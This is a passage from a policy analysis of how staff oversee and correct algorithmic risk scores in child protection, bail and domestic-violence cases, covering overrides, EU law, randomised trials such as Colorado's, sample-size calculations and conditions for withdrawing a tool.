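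In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted the model within the limit of 10, 18.2 for those who used it unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. People randomly offered limited rather than free adjustment also did better as a group, so the advantage of limited adjustment may not be due only to more careful people choosing it. People who had been allowed to adjust the model in the first round were later more willing to use it unchanged (30 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been allowed to).

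Letting people adjust a model's recommendations can improve accuracy by getting them to use the model at all, but it can also reduce accuracy. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate participant. Letting them monitor and adjust the recommendation raised the share who chose the algorithm by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and the final decisions became less accurate.

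These results are compatible because people who rejected the algorithm had different alternatives. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, they fell back on their own forecasts, which were much worse, so greater uptake was worth some bad adjustments. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, they got equally accurate advice from a person, so greater uptake didn't make up for the bad adjustments. An agency whose staff must look at a score anyway probably has less to gain from uptake than the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the user is, and whether the user can examine the inputs.

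The people making forecasts about pupils also had only the nine facts that the model used, so they had little reason to depart from it. Sales forecasters often have information that the model lacks, such as plans for a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies whose staff adjusted the output of statistical software. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. The staff probably made large adjustments when they knew something important and small ones when they only had a hunch.

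At those companies, a limit like the experiment's 2 percentiles would have blocked the useful changes and allowed the harmful ones. For a hotline, where the caller's account can be decisive, it may be better to set a minimum change, so that a screener changes the score only if she has grounds to move it by a whole category. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information of their own.

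### Reasons and approval

Having to give a reason should discourage people from adjusting the algorithm's output on a hunch, but there is little evidence that the effect lasts. A 2011 Kentucky law steered judges towards releasing defendants without money bail if their risk scores were low or moderate, and required judges to give a reason if they decided otherwise. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that bail decisions changed considerably at first, but judges drifted back towards their old habits over the following years.

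A free-text box also invites answers such as "professional judgment", which nobody can check or count. A short list would probably be more useful:

- A fact in the record is wrong.
- An important fact is missing from the record.
- The risk is right, but the recommended action wouldn't help.
- The user thinks the model gives a known fact too much or too little weight.

Whoever maintains the database can handle factual errors. The developer should review users' disagreements with the algorithm's weights. The agency should be more reluctant to change a decision over these disagreements than over other corrections, because formulas usually weigh known facts better than people do.

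Requiring a supervisor's approval makes overrides rarer and better documented. In Allegheny, staff need approval only to close high-scoring calls, which pushes them towards investigating. That makes sense only if missing harm is sufficiently worse than investigating needlessly. Approval also adds little if the supervisor has no way to check the reason for the override. She can't judge from a file how frightened a caller sounded, for example, but she can ring the caller back.

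VioGén has a sensible rule for staff shortages. If an officer sets a risk level that requires more protection than she has the staff to provide, she has to tell a superior and record the shortage in the system, so she doesn't have to pretend that the danger is lower. In Allegheny, by contrast, one supervisor closed a report partly to spare overworked caseworkers, and anyone who later read the log could have mistaken the decision for a judgment about the family.

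### Combining two judgments by formula

Even users with useful private information often give it the wrong weight. In Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Psychologists call such facts broken-leg cues, and people treat too many facts this way.

Users may also not know what information the model already includes, so a screener who raises a score because of an arrest may be counting the arrest twice. People see patterns in chance events and weigh the same fact differently on different days. Their hopes also influence their corrections. In the supply-chain data, upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

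One solution is to have users give their own estimate before they see the model's, then have the software combine the two. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) tested this on business forecasts, such as how many customers would redeem a coupon. A plain average of the model's and the manager's forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

Suppose an employment office predicts how many weeks each new jobseeker will be out of work. The model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is *σ*<sub>m</sub> = 10 weeks, and the adviser's is *σ*<sub>u</sub> = 14 weeks. Neither is too high or too low on average. The correlation between their errors is only *ρ* = 0.2, because the model has the records and the adviser has met the person. If the office gives the model's estimate a weight of *w* and the adviser's a weight of 1 − *w*, the average squared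 error of the combination is

*w*²*σ*<sub>m</sub>² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*<sub>u</sub>² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*<sub>m</sub>*σ*<sub>u</sub>.

The best weight for the model is

*w* = (*σ*<sub>u</sub>² − *ρσ*<sub>m</sub>*σ*<sub>u</sub>) / (*σ*<sub>m</sub>² + *σ*<sub>u</sub>² − 2*ρσ*<sub>m</sub>*σ*<sub>u</sub>) = (196 − 28) / (100 + 196 − 56) = 0.7.

| Method | Weight on the adviser's estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
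| Model alone | 0 | 10.0 weeks |
| Adviser alone | 1 | 14.0 weeks |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 9.4 weeks |
| Best formula | 0.3 | 8.9 weeks |
| Adviser adjusts freely | 0 in half the cases, 0.6 in the others | 10.0 weeks |

In the last row, the adviser gives her own estimate an average weight of 0.3, which is the best weight, yet she does no better than the model alone. She ignores what she knows in half the cases and relies on it too much in the other half. This assumes she chooses at random when to adjust. If she adjusted only when she knew more than the model, she could beat the formula.

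The formula therefore works best when the user knows something moderately useful in most cases, while free adjustment works best when she knows something decisive in a few. For example, if a jobseeker has signed a contract that starts on Monday, the adviser's estimate is zero weeks, but if the model predicts 20, the formula gives 14, which is absurd. An office could use the formula for ordinary cases and let advisers declare an exception when they can name a fact that a colleague could check.

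The adviser also has to make her estimate before seeing the model's prediction, because otherwise she will tend to repeat its errors. If her typical error is still 14 weeks, adding her estimate no longer improves on the model alone once the correlation between her errors and the model's reaches *σ*<sub>m</sub>/*σ*<sub>u</sub>, here about 0.71.

At a hotline, selective labels make the weights hard to estimate. A plain average of the user's and the model's estimates is a reasonable start, unless the user is much less accurate than the model. In the example, it is only half a week worse than the best formula. If the screener still makes the final decision, the software must show her the combined estimate as advice, and she may adjust it again and undo part of the gain.

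### What a log of corrections can reveal

To learn from corrections, an agency needs to log the old value, the new value, the reason for the change and any estimate the user made before seeing the score. Suppose screeners normally raise the score on 10 per cent of calls, but raise it on 12 of 30 calls about families who have just moved from a neighbouring county. This would hardly ever happen by chance, so the agency should check whether it is receiving that county's records. With such a log, Allegheny might have found its false zeros earlier.

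Under a rule that lets officers raise VioGén's risk levels but not lower them, a fault that made the levels too high would not appear in the log of overrides. The ministry could let officers record that a level seems too high without letting them change it.

A correction records what the user believed, which may be wrong, so retraining the model on the corrected levels can teach it users' mistakes. A model trained on the decisions of the less accurate bail judges would learn their reluctance to release people with an out-of-state address, and the next judge would receive it as the algorithm's advice.

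Uncorrected cases are also a problem. If officers keep the automatic level 95 per cent of the time, 95 per cent of the new training labels are copies of the old model's output. The new model's output will match the old one's, and a careless developer could take this as confirmation that both are right.

Treating corrections as leads to investigate is safer. The agency can fix a wrong input as soon as someone has checked it. If users keep mentioning a fact for which the model has no field, the developer can add one and estimate its weight from later outcomes, adjusting for selective labels and the effects of any help.

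The Spanish ministry has revised VioGén by studying what happened to the women it had assessed. Some had been murdered after the system rated their risk as low or not appreciable. Researchers found that only 13 of the form's 35 indicators predicted homicide to a statistically significant degree. Since 2019 the software has used these 13 in a separate scale for very serious or lethal violence. If that scale shows a high risk, the software raises a low level to medium or high without an officer having to notice the danger.

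Such repairs take time. El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026) reported in January that officials expected to drop some indicators that no longer had statistical importance and to add others, including attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. They planned to make the changes that year. In December, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the ministry was still preparing the new protocol, after an analysis of dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government would have to introduce it. Until then, officers can raise the risk level when they learn of a danger that the form doesn't cover, which seems a good use of an override.

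### Correction requests from affected people

Affected people are often the first to know that a record is wrong. For example, a father who has never been to jail knows that a jail booking in his record belongs to someone else, but he can correct the error only if he can see it.

Under the Spanish instruction, officers must tell the woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it. She can then point out, for example, that they missed an earlier threat. In an evaluation completed before this instruction, Martínez Garay found that people lacked adequate access to their assessments and personal data. The accused man also has an interest in correcting false statements about himself, but his access needs limits because full access could reveal what the woman told the police or where she is living.

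An agency also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Australia's Robodebt scheme left people to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years before. It would have been fairer to suspend each debt until an official had checked the income records. People with little time, money or confidence will request fewer corrections, so when one complaint reveals a fault, the agency should look for the same fault in everyone's files.

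People may value being able to contest a decision more than knowing that an official oversees the algorithm. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge a hypothetical loan decision. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel they had been informed more fairly. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

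Nobody in the study had actually been refused a loan, and a parent who has lost custody of a child may feel differently. But the result is plausible, because applicants can explain their circumstances in an appeal but not to an official they never meet. Participants' comments also show a tension between wanting a person involved and wanting a quick decision.

### What EU law requires

When a company relies on a contract or consent to make a fully automated decision, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives the affected person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. If a national law permits the decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

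On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only supplied scores and made no decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

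An agency therefore can't assume that Article 22 doesn't apply to a tool just because a person makes the final decision. The court gave no percentage at which reliance on a tool becomes too strong. An agency would be in a better position if it could show that its users have the information, time and authority to reach a different result, and that they sometimes do. For police work such as VioGén's, the main rules come from a separate EU directive on data in law enforcement, which also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

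Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk systems include many tools for welfare, policing and the courts. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

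These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as welfare and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's list includes tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and VioGén seems to fit. Martínez Garay argues that the current version isn't an AI system under the Act because it doesn't learn after deployment. This is debatable, since under the Act's definition a system "may" adapt but doesn't have to. If the Act applies, Spain may have to explain how officers can reverse VioGén's risk level when they aren't allowed to lower it.

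### Green's objection to required oversight

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, thinks that requirements like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of oversight still makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool fails, the blame tends to fall on the frontline worker instead of the officials who chose it or the company that built it.

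He would have an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan before the agency adopts it.

In Allegheny, staff made up for many wrong scores caused by a broken data feed, which is some evidence that people can oversee an algorithm. But staff who can do this may still be unable to correct for a model that predicts the wrong target.

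Another reply is that if the law no longer requires a human reviewer, an agency may keep the tool and let the software decide alone, as Centrelink did. Green's proposal partly addresses this worry, because the agency would have to justify the algorithm with or without a reviewer. But the proposal depends on somebody being willing to refuse permission, and a determined agency can produce a long justification for almost anything.

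People may also have a right to be heard by someone who can change the decision, whether or not hearings make decisions more accurate on average. This argument seems right for appeals, where the official listens to the affected person, but it is a much weaker reason to have an official approve hundreds of scores a day without meeting anyone.

Green's objection is most convincing when an agency justifies buying a tool by pointing to human oversight. The agency can ask whether the tool would be acceptable if staff followed it every time. If not, it needs evidence that its own staff will catch the errors that matter under their real workload, and that they will have the power to act on what they find.

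## Testing and monitoring people and algorithm together

Only testing staff and algorithm together can show whether staff will catch the errors that matter, because a model's accuracy doesn't determine how well the two perform jointly. Suppose a county is choosing between two models and tests each on 100 closed calls for which a panel of senior caseworkers has agreed on the right decision.

| Correct decisions (of 100) | Model A | Model B |
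|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 75 | 75 |
| Algorithm alone | 80 | 85 |
| Screener with the algorithm | 84 | 82 |

Model B is more accurate than Model A, but it mostly goes wrong on calls that screeners also find hard, so they rarely catch its mistakes. Model A mostly goes wrong on families whose circumstances have just changed, and callers often mention the change, so screeners can correct it. A county that tested the models without screeners would buy B and get worse decisions than it would with A.

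The county should compare screeners who have the tool with screeners who don't to decide whether to introduce it. Both models pass this test. Comparing the last two rows shows whether the screener adds anything to the algorithm. She does with model A, because the two together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. With model B, she would do better to follow every recommendation. Even if the law forbids automated decisions, the county should know how much accuracy it gives up by leaving the decision to her.

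Better decisions may also help fewer children than the county expects. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reported children will come to harm without a visit, and a visit prevents the harm half the time. If screeners miss four of the 10 without a score and two with it, the tool halves the number of missed children but reduces the number who come to harm only from seven to six.

### The meta-analysis of people working with AI

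*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. But they did better than people alone, so the experiments don't suggest that AI advice usually harms decisions.

People often misreport this finding. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the gap as a Hedges' g of −0.23, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. But it also writes that combining people and AI produces worse outcomes "than either working alone", which would mean that people did worse with AI than without it.

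Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing. Both patterns are discouraging for agencies that want their staff to make decisions with help from a formula that already outperforms them.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few can have used language models like today's. But the pattern also appeared in two later trials, in which Everett and colleagues and Goh and colleagues found that doctors using AI scored lower on average than the AI alone. Still, a county can't tell from an average over such different tasks how its own screeners would do, particularly if they hear things from callers that the model never receives.

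### The Colorado trial

The most direct evidence from child protection comes from *Better Together*, in which Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a randomised trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings, read out what callers had said and decided together which families to investigate. The first time a family came up, software randomly assigned it to one of two groups, and it stayed there if someone reported it again. The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in only one of the groups.

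The model predicted placement in foster care within two years and had an AUC of 0.76. It relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and used nothing from the current call, so the team always had some information the model lacked. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in 73 per cent of the cases where it was available, so they consulted it at least that often.

Grimon and Mills linked the 4,681 children to statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's own decisions. They combined six equally weighted kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment into a harm index. The index has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among children without a score. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

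| Outcome | Without the score | Change with access to it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority visits per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits for drugs or alcohol per child | 0.08 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with diagnosed maltreatment per child | 0.01 | −16% | 0.585 |

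The other two kinds of visit also became less frequent. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than those who didn't, so the average effect is about a ninth of that difference.

Teams with the score seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate within each range of scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or even more of those with high scores. Children whose reports they closed went on to have a somewhat lower harm index than children whose reports teams closed without the score. Among the families they investigated, caseworkers found injuries on about 11 per cent of children, up from 6 per cent. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which the team's notes mentioned uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history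 and let them focus more on what had changed.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

State law requires some investigations and rules out others whatever the score, so the trial couldn't include a group in which the algorithm decided. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in such a group by supposing that, among the children without scores, the county had investigated the 30 per cent with the highest predicted risk, the same share that the teams investigated.

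| Team's decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm if the algorithm had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Close | Close | As recorded |
| Investigate | Close | Assumed to be no worse than recorded |
| Close | Investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit from the visit |

The third row favours the algorithm, because some of these children would probably have come to more harm without a visit. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone if a visit lowers a child's index by less than 1, and about equally well if it lowers it by more. The difference was not statistically significant for any realistic benefit from a visit. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that teams did better with the score than without it, and much weaker evidence that they did better than the algorithm alone would have. The algorithm also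 ignores the current call, and a model that used the caller's account might do better.

A second comparison is relevant to rules like Allegheny's, which require an investigation at high scores. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, the harm index was almost 0.6 above average when teams couldn't see the score and only 0.1 above when they could. Teams that could see the score had apparently found most of the children such a rule would have caught, although the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

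### Weaknesses of the Colorado trial

The researchers had not specified the harm index in advance. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists register planned trials, listed many outcomes from the start. In September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the hospital records arrived, the researchers added details of the hospital outcomes, still without an index. A researcher who can choose among several ways of combining outcomes has several chances of getting a *p*-value below 0.05. Four other combinations in *Better Together* gave *p*-values from 0.045 to 0.10, so the result doesn't depend on one particular formula, but it is always close to the 0.05 threshold. The fall of 60 per cent in the most severe cases looks more convincing, but the researchers hadn't registered that analysis either. The injury result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 43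 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent.

The results on race are weaker still. Only 170 of the children were Black. When teams could not see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the gap almost vanished when they could see it. But some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children, and the preregistered version of the analysis gave no significant result. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income all narrowed by more than half, but these results were not statistically significant either. An earlier draft had reported a highly significant joint result for these gaps, caused by a software error.

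The analysis leaves out about a third of the 6,852 children whom the software had scored and randomised. The reasons include a sibling already in the trial, calls that went to other teams, and a coding fault that overwrote some children's groups. The remaining groups looked alike in the recorded data. The software failed to show a score for 11 per cent of the children who should have had one, and these children did about as well as those without access. This would be expected if the score itself made the difference, but the comparison is too small to be strong evidence.

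The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the tool, also supplied the scores and the record of which families were in which group. The original registry entry listed an investigator from Auckland University of Technology, where the centre is based, but the researchers later removed that person. The hospital records came from elsewhere, which limits how far these ties could have affected the outcome. But an independent team should repeat the trial in a different kind of county. This county is 92 per cent white and richer than average, and its staff are used to deciding in teams. It investigates 30 per cent of reports, compared with about half nationally.

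Other trials have been inconclusive. In Northampton, Baron and colleagues found more placements for high-risk children and fewer later reports, but in Colorado neither changed significantly. Colorado's Douglas County started a year-long trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. It randomised teams and days instead of families, so a family could have a score on one call and none on the next. If each call had an even chance of getting a score, three in four families with two calls would get at least one, which makes it harder to compare families with and without scores. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on children's health.

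### Dane County and the effect of trial design

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score that New Jersey's judges also use. One judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. The researchers reported in 2023 that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Later, Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed the same trial and found that the score didn't make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have led to worse decisions.

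This is useful evidence about one judge, but it may not show what would happen if the court used the score in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the design of a trial can change how much people respond to the algorithm. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently may ignore a score that she sees in only half of her cases. In the simplest version of their model, she follows the score whenever the share of her past cases that included a score exceeds a threshold *τ*. If *τ* is 60 per cent, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases will find no effect, even though she would follow the score if the court provided it in every case.

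A judge may also respond less to the tool if it labels more people high-risk than the court can deal with, or if she learns that it has made many mistakes. Both possibilities depend on the researchers' choices, such as the threshold and the model. Standard analyses assume that showing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others, and any such reaction would break that assumption.

Raji and Liu support their argument with psychological research and simulations based on the Dane County data, so it remains unknown whether the judge there reacted this way. A court could test for this reaction by randomly assigning some judges to see the score in a quarter of their cases, others in half and others in all, but it would need far more than one judge. The Colorado teams saw the score for a little over half the families and still seem to have used it, which suggests that partial exposure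 doesn't always make people ignore a tool.

### Los Angeles and comparisons without randomisation

Los Angeles County makes a larger claim than Colorado on weaker evidence. Its model uses 292 features to predict placement in foster care within 24 months. Since August 2021, investigations that score in the top tenth and involve a child aged ten or younger have received extra supervision, at first in three offices. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that deaths and near-deaths after these investigations were 23 per cent lower than after equally high-risk investigations in other offices.

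According to Los Angeles County DCFS, the pilot combined the score with closer supervision and earlier contact with community organisations, so the comparison tests all three together. Supervision might have helped just as much if managers had chosen the families without a model. The three pilot offices may also have differed from the others in staff, leadership or neighbourhood. The 2026 report gives neither the number of deaths nor the offices' earlier rates, so readers can't check whether the pilot offices already had fewer deaths. Some of its authors also helped develop the model.

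AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, but the same report treats the model's AUC of 0.83 as accuracy, stating that the model "correctly classified outcomes in 83% of test cases". The report's other figures imply that flagging the highest-scoring tenth of children would classify about 88 per cent correctly, compared with 87 per cent if nobody were flagged.

People soon repeat figures like the 23 per cent without their context. FREOPP, a think tank, attributes the same reduction in deaths and near-deaths to Allegheny County, apparently by mistake. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) mostly compares the periods before and after the county introduced its tool. It lists other changes the county made at the same time, and says there were probably too few cases to detect changes in screeners' consistency by age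 or race.

Between June 2025 and June 2026, Los Angeles extended the programme to its 16 remaining offices in four waves. If it had chosen the order at random, it could have learned more with little extra effort by comparing offices already in the programme with those still waiting to join.

### How many cases a trial needs

Rare outcomes make it hard to test a tool for the same reason that they make it hard to build one. Suppose a county wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of cases it needs in each group is

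*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

For a fall from 1 to 0.8 per cent, this is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0079) / 0.000004, or about 35,000. The tool lowers the risk by a fifth in every row of this table:

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1,450 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
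| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 350,000 |

A hotline with 250 calls a week would need more than five years to collect two groups of 35,000 calls. It would need larger groups if it counted children instead of calls, because siblings tend to have similar outcomes. With two children per family and a correlation of 0.4 between them, the values Grimon and Mills used in their calculation, each group would need 49,000 children, or 40 per cent more. A trial the size of Colorado's would probably detect a change in an outcome with a 1 per cent rate only if the tool cut that rate by about two thirds. This explains why Grimon and Mills used hospital visits, which are much more common than deaths.

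A county that can't run such a trial has several substitutes:

| Substitute | What the county gives up |
|---|---|
| A more common outcome, such as injury admissions | Some of the link to the harm it most wants to prevent |
| An index of several outcomes | A result that is easy to interpret; the weights are also open to dispute |
| A trial across several counties | Knowledge of whether the tool works in any one of them |
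| Offices that start in random order | A lasting comparison group; with few offices, one unusual office can change the result |
| Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off | Knowledge about all other cases |
| A test on closed cases | Real time pressure, blame and consequences for families |
| Comparing the periods before and after | Any sure way to separate the tool from other changes |

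Testing on closed cases is the cheapest way to compare the user, the algorithm and the two together, and it can rule out a tool that makes decisions worse even under good conditions. Comparing cases just above and below a cut-off suits places like Allegheny. It shows how the mandatory label affects families with scores near 18, but not whether the score helps with other families. Introducing a tool to offices in random order is probably the best choice for a large agency that has already decided to adopt it, since some offices have to start first anyway.

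### Silent running, limited trial, full use

A county can introduce a tool in three stages and decide before each one what would stop it from going further.

In the first stage the software scores every new call, but screeners don't see the scores. In eight weeks, a county with 250 calls a week would score about 2,000 calls, enough to find out whether scores arrive in time and whether the live inputs match the source records. In Colorado, 9 per cent of calls had no score, mostly because they came in outside office hours or were emergencies. This stage also records what screeners decide without the scores, which the county can no longer observe once everyone has them. It should be short, because some calls will get very high scores that nobody acts on.

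The second stage is a limited trial in which the county randomly assigns each family to a group and keeps it there if someone reports the family again. Before the first call, the county should publish the one main outcome it will measure, the exact formula for any index, and the date of the final analysis. Someone who neither built nor bought the tool should control the random assignment. The county should also record screeners' first judgments on at least a sample of calls to measure over-reliance on the tool.

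Managers will want to see early results during the trial. If they test for a difference at the 5 per cent level five times, they have about a 14 per cent chance of finding one even if the tool has no effect. The plan should therefore require stronger evidence that the tool works before the trial can be ended early for that reason. Weaker evidence that children are doing worse can justify a pause.

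Once the tool is in full use, the county can keep withholding the score for a random tenth of families. With 13,000 calls a year, that leaves about 1,300 for comparison. This is too few to detect a change in deaths, but enough over a couple of years to show whether the score still affects decisions and later reports. Some staff will object to withholding a tool they believe protects children. Their objection is strong if a trial has shown a clear benefit, but much weaker if the county has only a before-and-after comparison.

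### What to watch

Managers should track how often each screener overrides the tool, and for which families, but rates based on few calls can mislead them. If screeners close a quarter of high-scoring calls on average, about one in ten screeners with 20 such calls would close 8 or more by chance alone. A difference between groups of families may also have a good reason, so managers should read the files before blaming the staff.

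To check whether overrides are right, a second screener can review a random sample of the high-scoring calls that colleagues closed. If the reviewer finds danger in 15 of 100 calls, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9 to 23 per cent. The break-even point given earlier was 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, so the county can be fairly sure that screeners are closing too many of these calls.

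The county can check whether staff notice wrong scores by adding test cases to the queue, such as old calls with new names and a deliberately false score. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. Staff should know that test cases exist, and the software has to remove each one before anybody visits a real address. If screeners accept the false score in 12 of 30 test cases, the true rate is probably between 25 and 58 per cent, so the results are more useful for assessing the whole office than for judging individuals.

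Live inputs need a separate check, because false zeros like those in Allegheny can leave a score looking normal. Each day, a clerk could compare the inputs for 20 randomly chosen calls with the original records. If a fault affects 5 per cent of calls, the clerk has a 64 per cent chance of finding it on the first day and more than 99 per cent within a working week.

### Conditions for stopping

The county should write down in advance what result will make it pause or withdraw the tool. Once it has paid for a system and announced it, almost any result can look like a reason to continue. Los Angeles, for example, planned only to collect information and did not decide what result would make it stop. In July 2025 it began using low scores to suggest which investigations regional offices might cancel, and in five months the tool flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations in three offices. Staff in all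 three said it sometimes flagged neglect reports that clearly needed an investigation, typically because the agency had little history on the family.

A three-month monitoring period was due to start in May 2026. According to Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, managers would report every week what they did with each flagged case, and the county would look for later reports about the children. The findings would "inform decisions" about further offices, but the plan sets no threshold for stopping the expansion. At the earlier rate, the three offices would produce about 230 flags in three months. Even if they cancelled all 230 investigations and no child came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.3 per cent (by a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of cases). The monitoring can reveal practical problems and gross errors, but it can't establish that cancelling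 these investigations is safe.

For the hotline with 250 calls a week, the conditions might look like this. The numbers are examples, and each county would have to justify its own.

| Measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Live inputs | More than 2 wrong inputs in 100 checked calls | Hide the affected scores the same day and review recent decisions |
| Number of flags | Outside the expected range for two weeks running | Look for drift or a broken data feed before the next refit |
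| Test cases | Staff accept more than half of the false low scores | Stop showing low scores until a new display does better |
| Closed high-scoring calls | Danger in 15 or more of 100 reviewed calls | Require a second opinion before closing |
| Missed danger in one group of families | Clearly higher than before the tool | Pause the tool for all families while an outside reviewer investigates |
| Main outcome of the trial | No worthwhile benefit by the published date | Withdraw the tool |

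A child's death should always lead to a review, but it shouldn't automatically end use of the tool, because one death is weak evidence of whether the tool raised or lowered the risk. The reviewer should check what score the screener saw, whether it was correct, and what she would probably have done without it.

Someone outside the team that bought the tool needs the authority to switch it off, and the office has to be able to work without it the next day. A county can prepare for this by hiding the tool's scores on one random day each month, which also gives it a regular sample of how well staff decide on their own.
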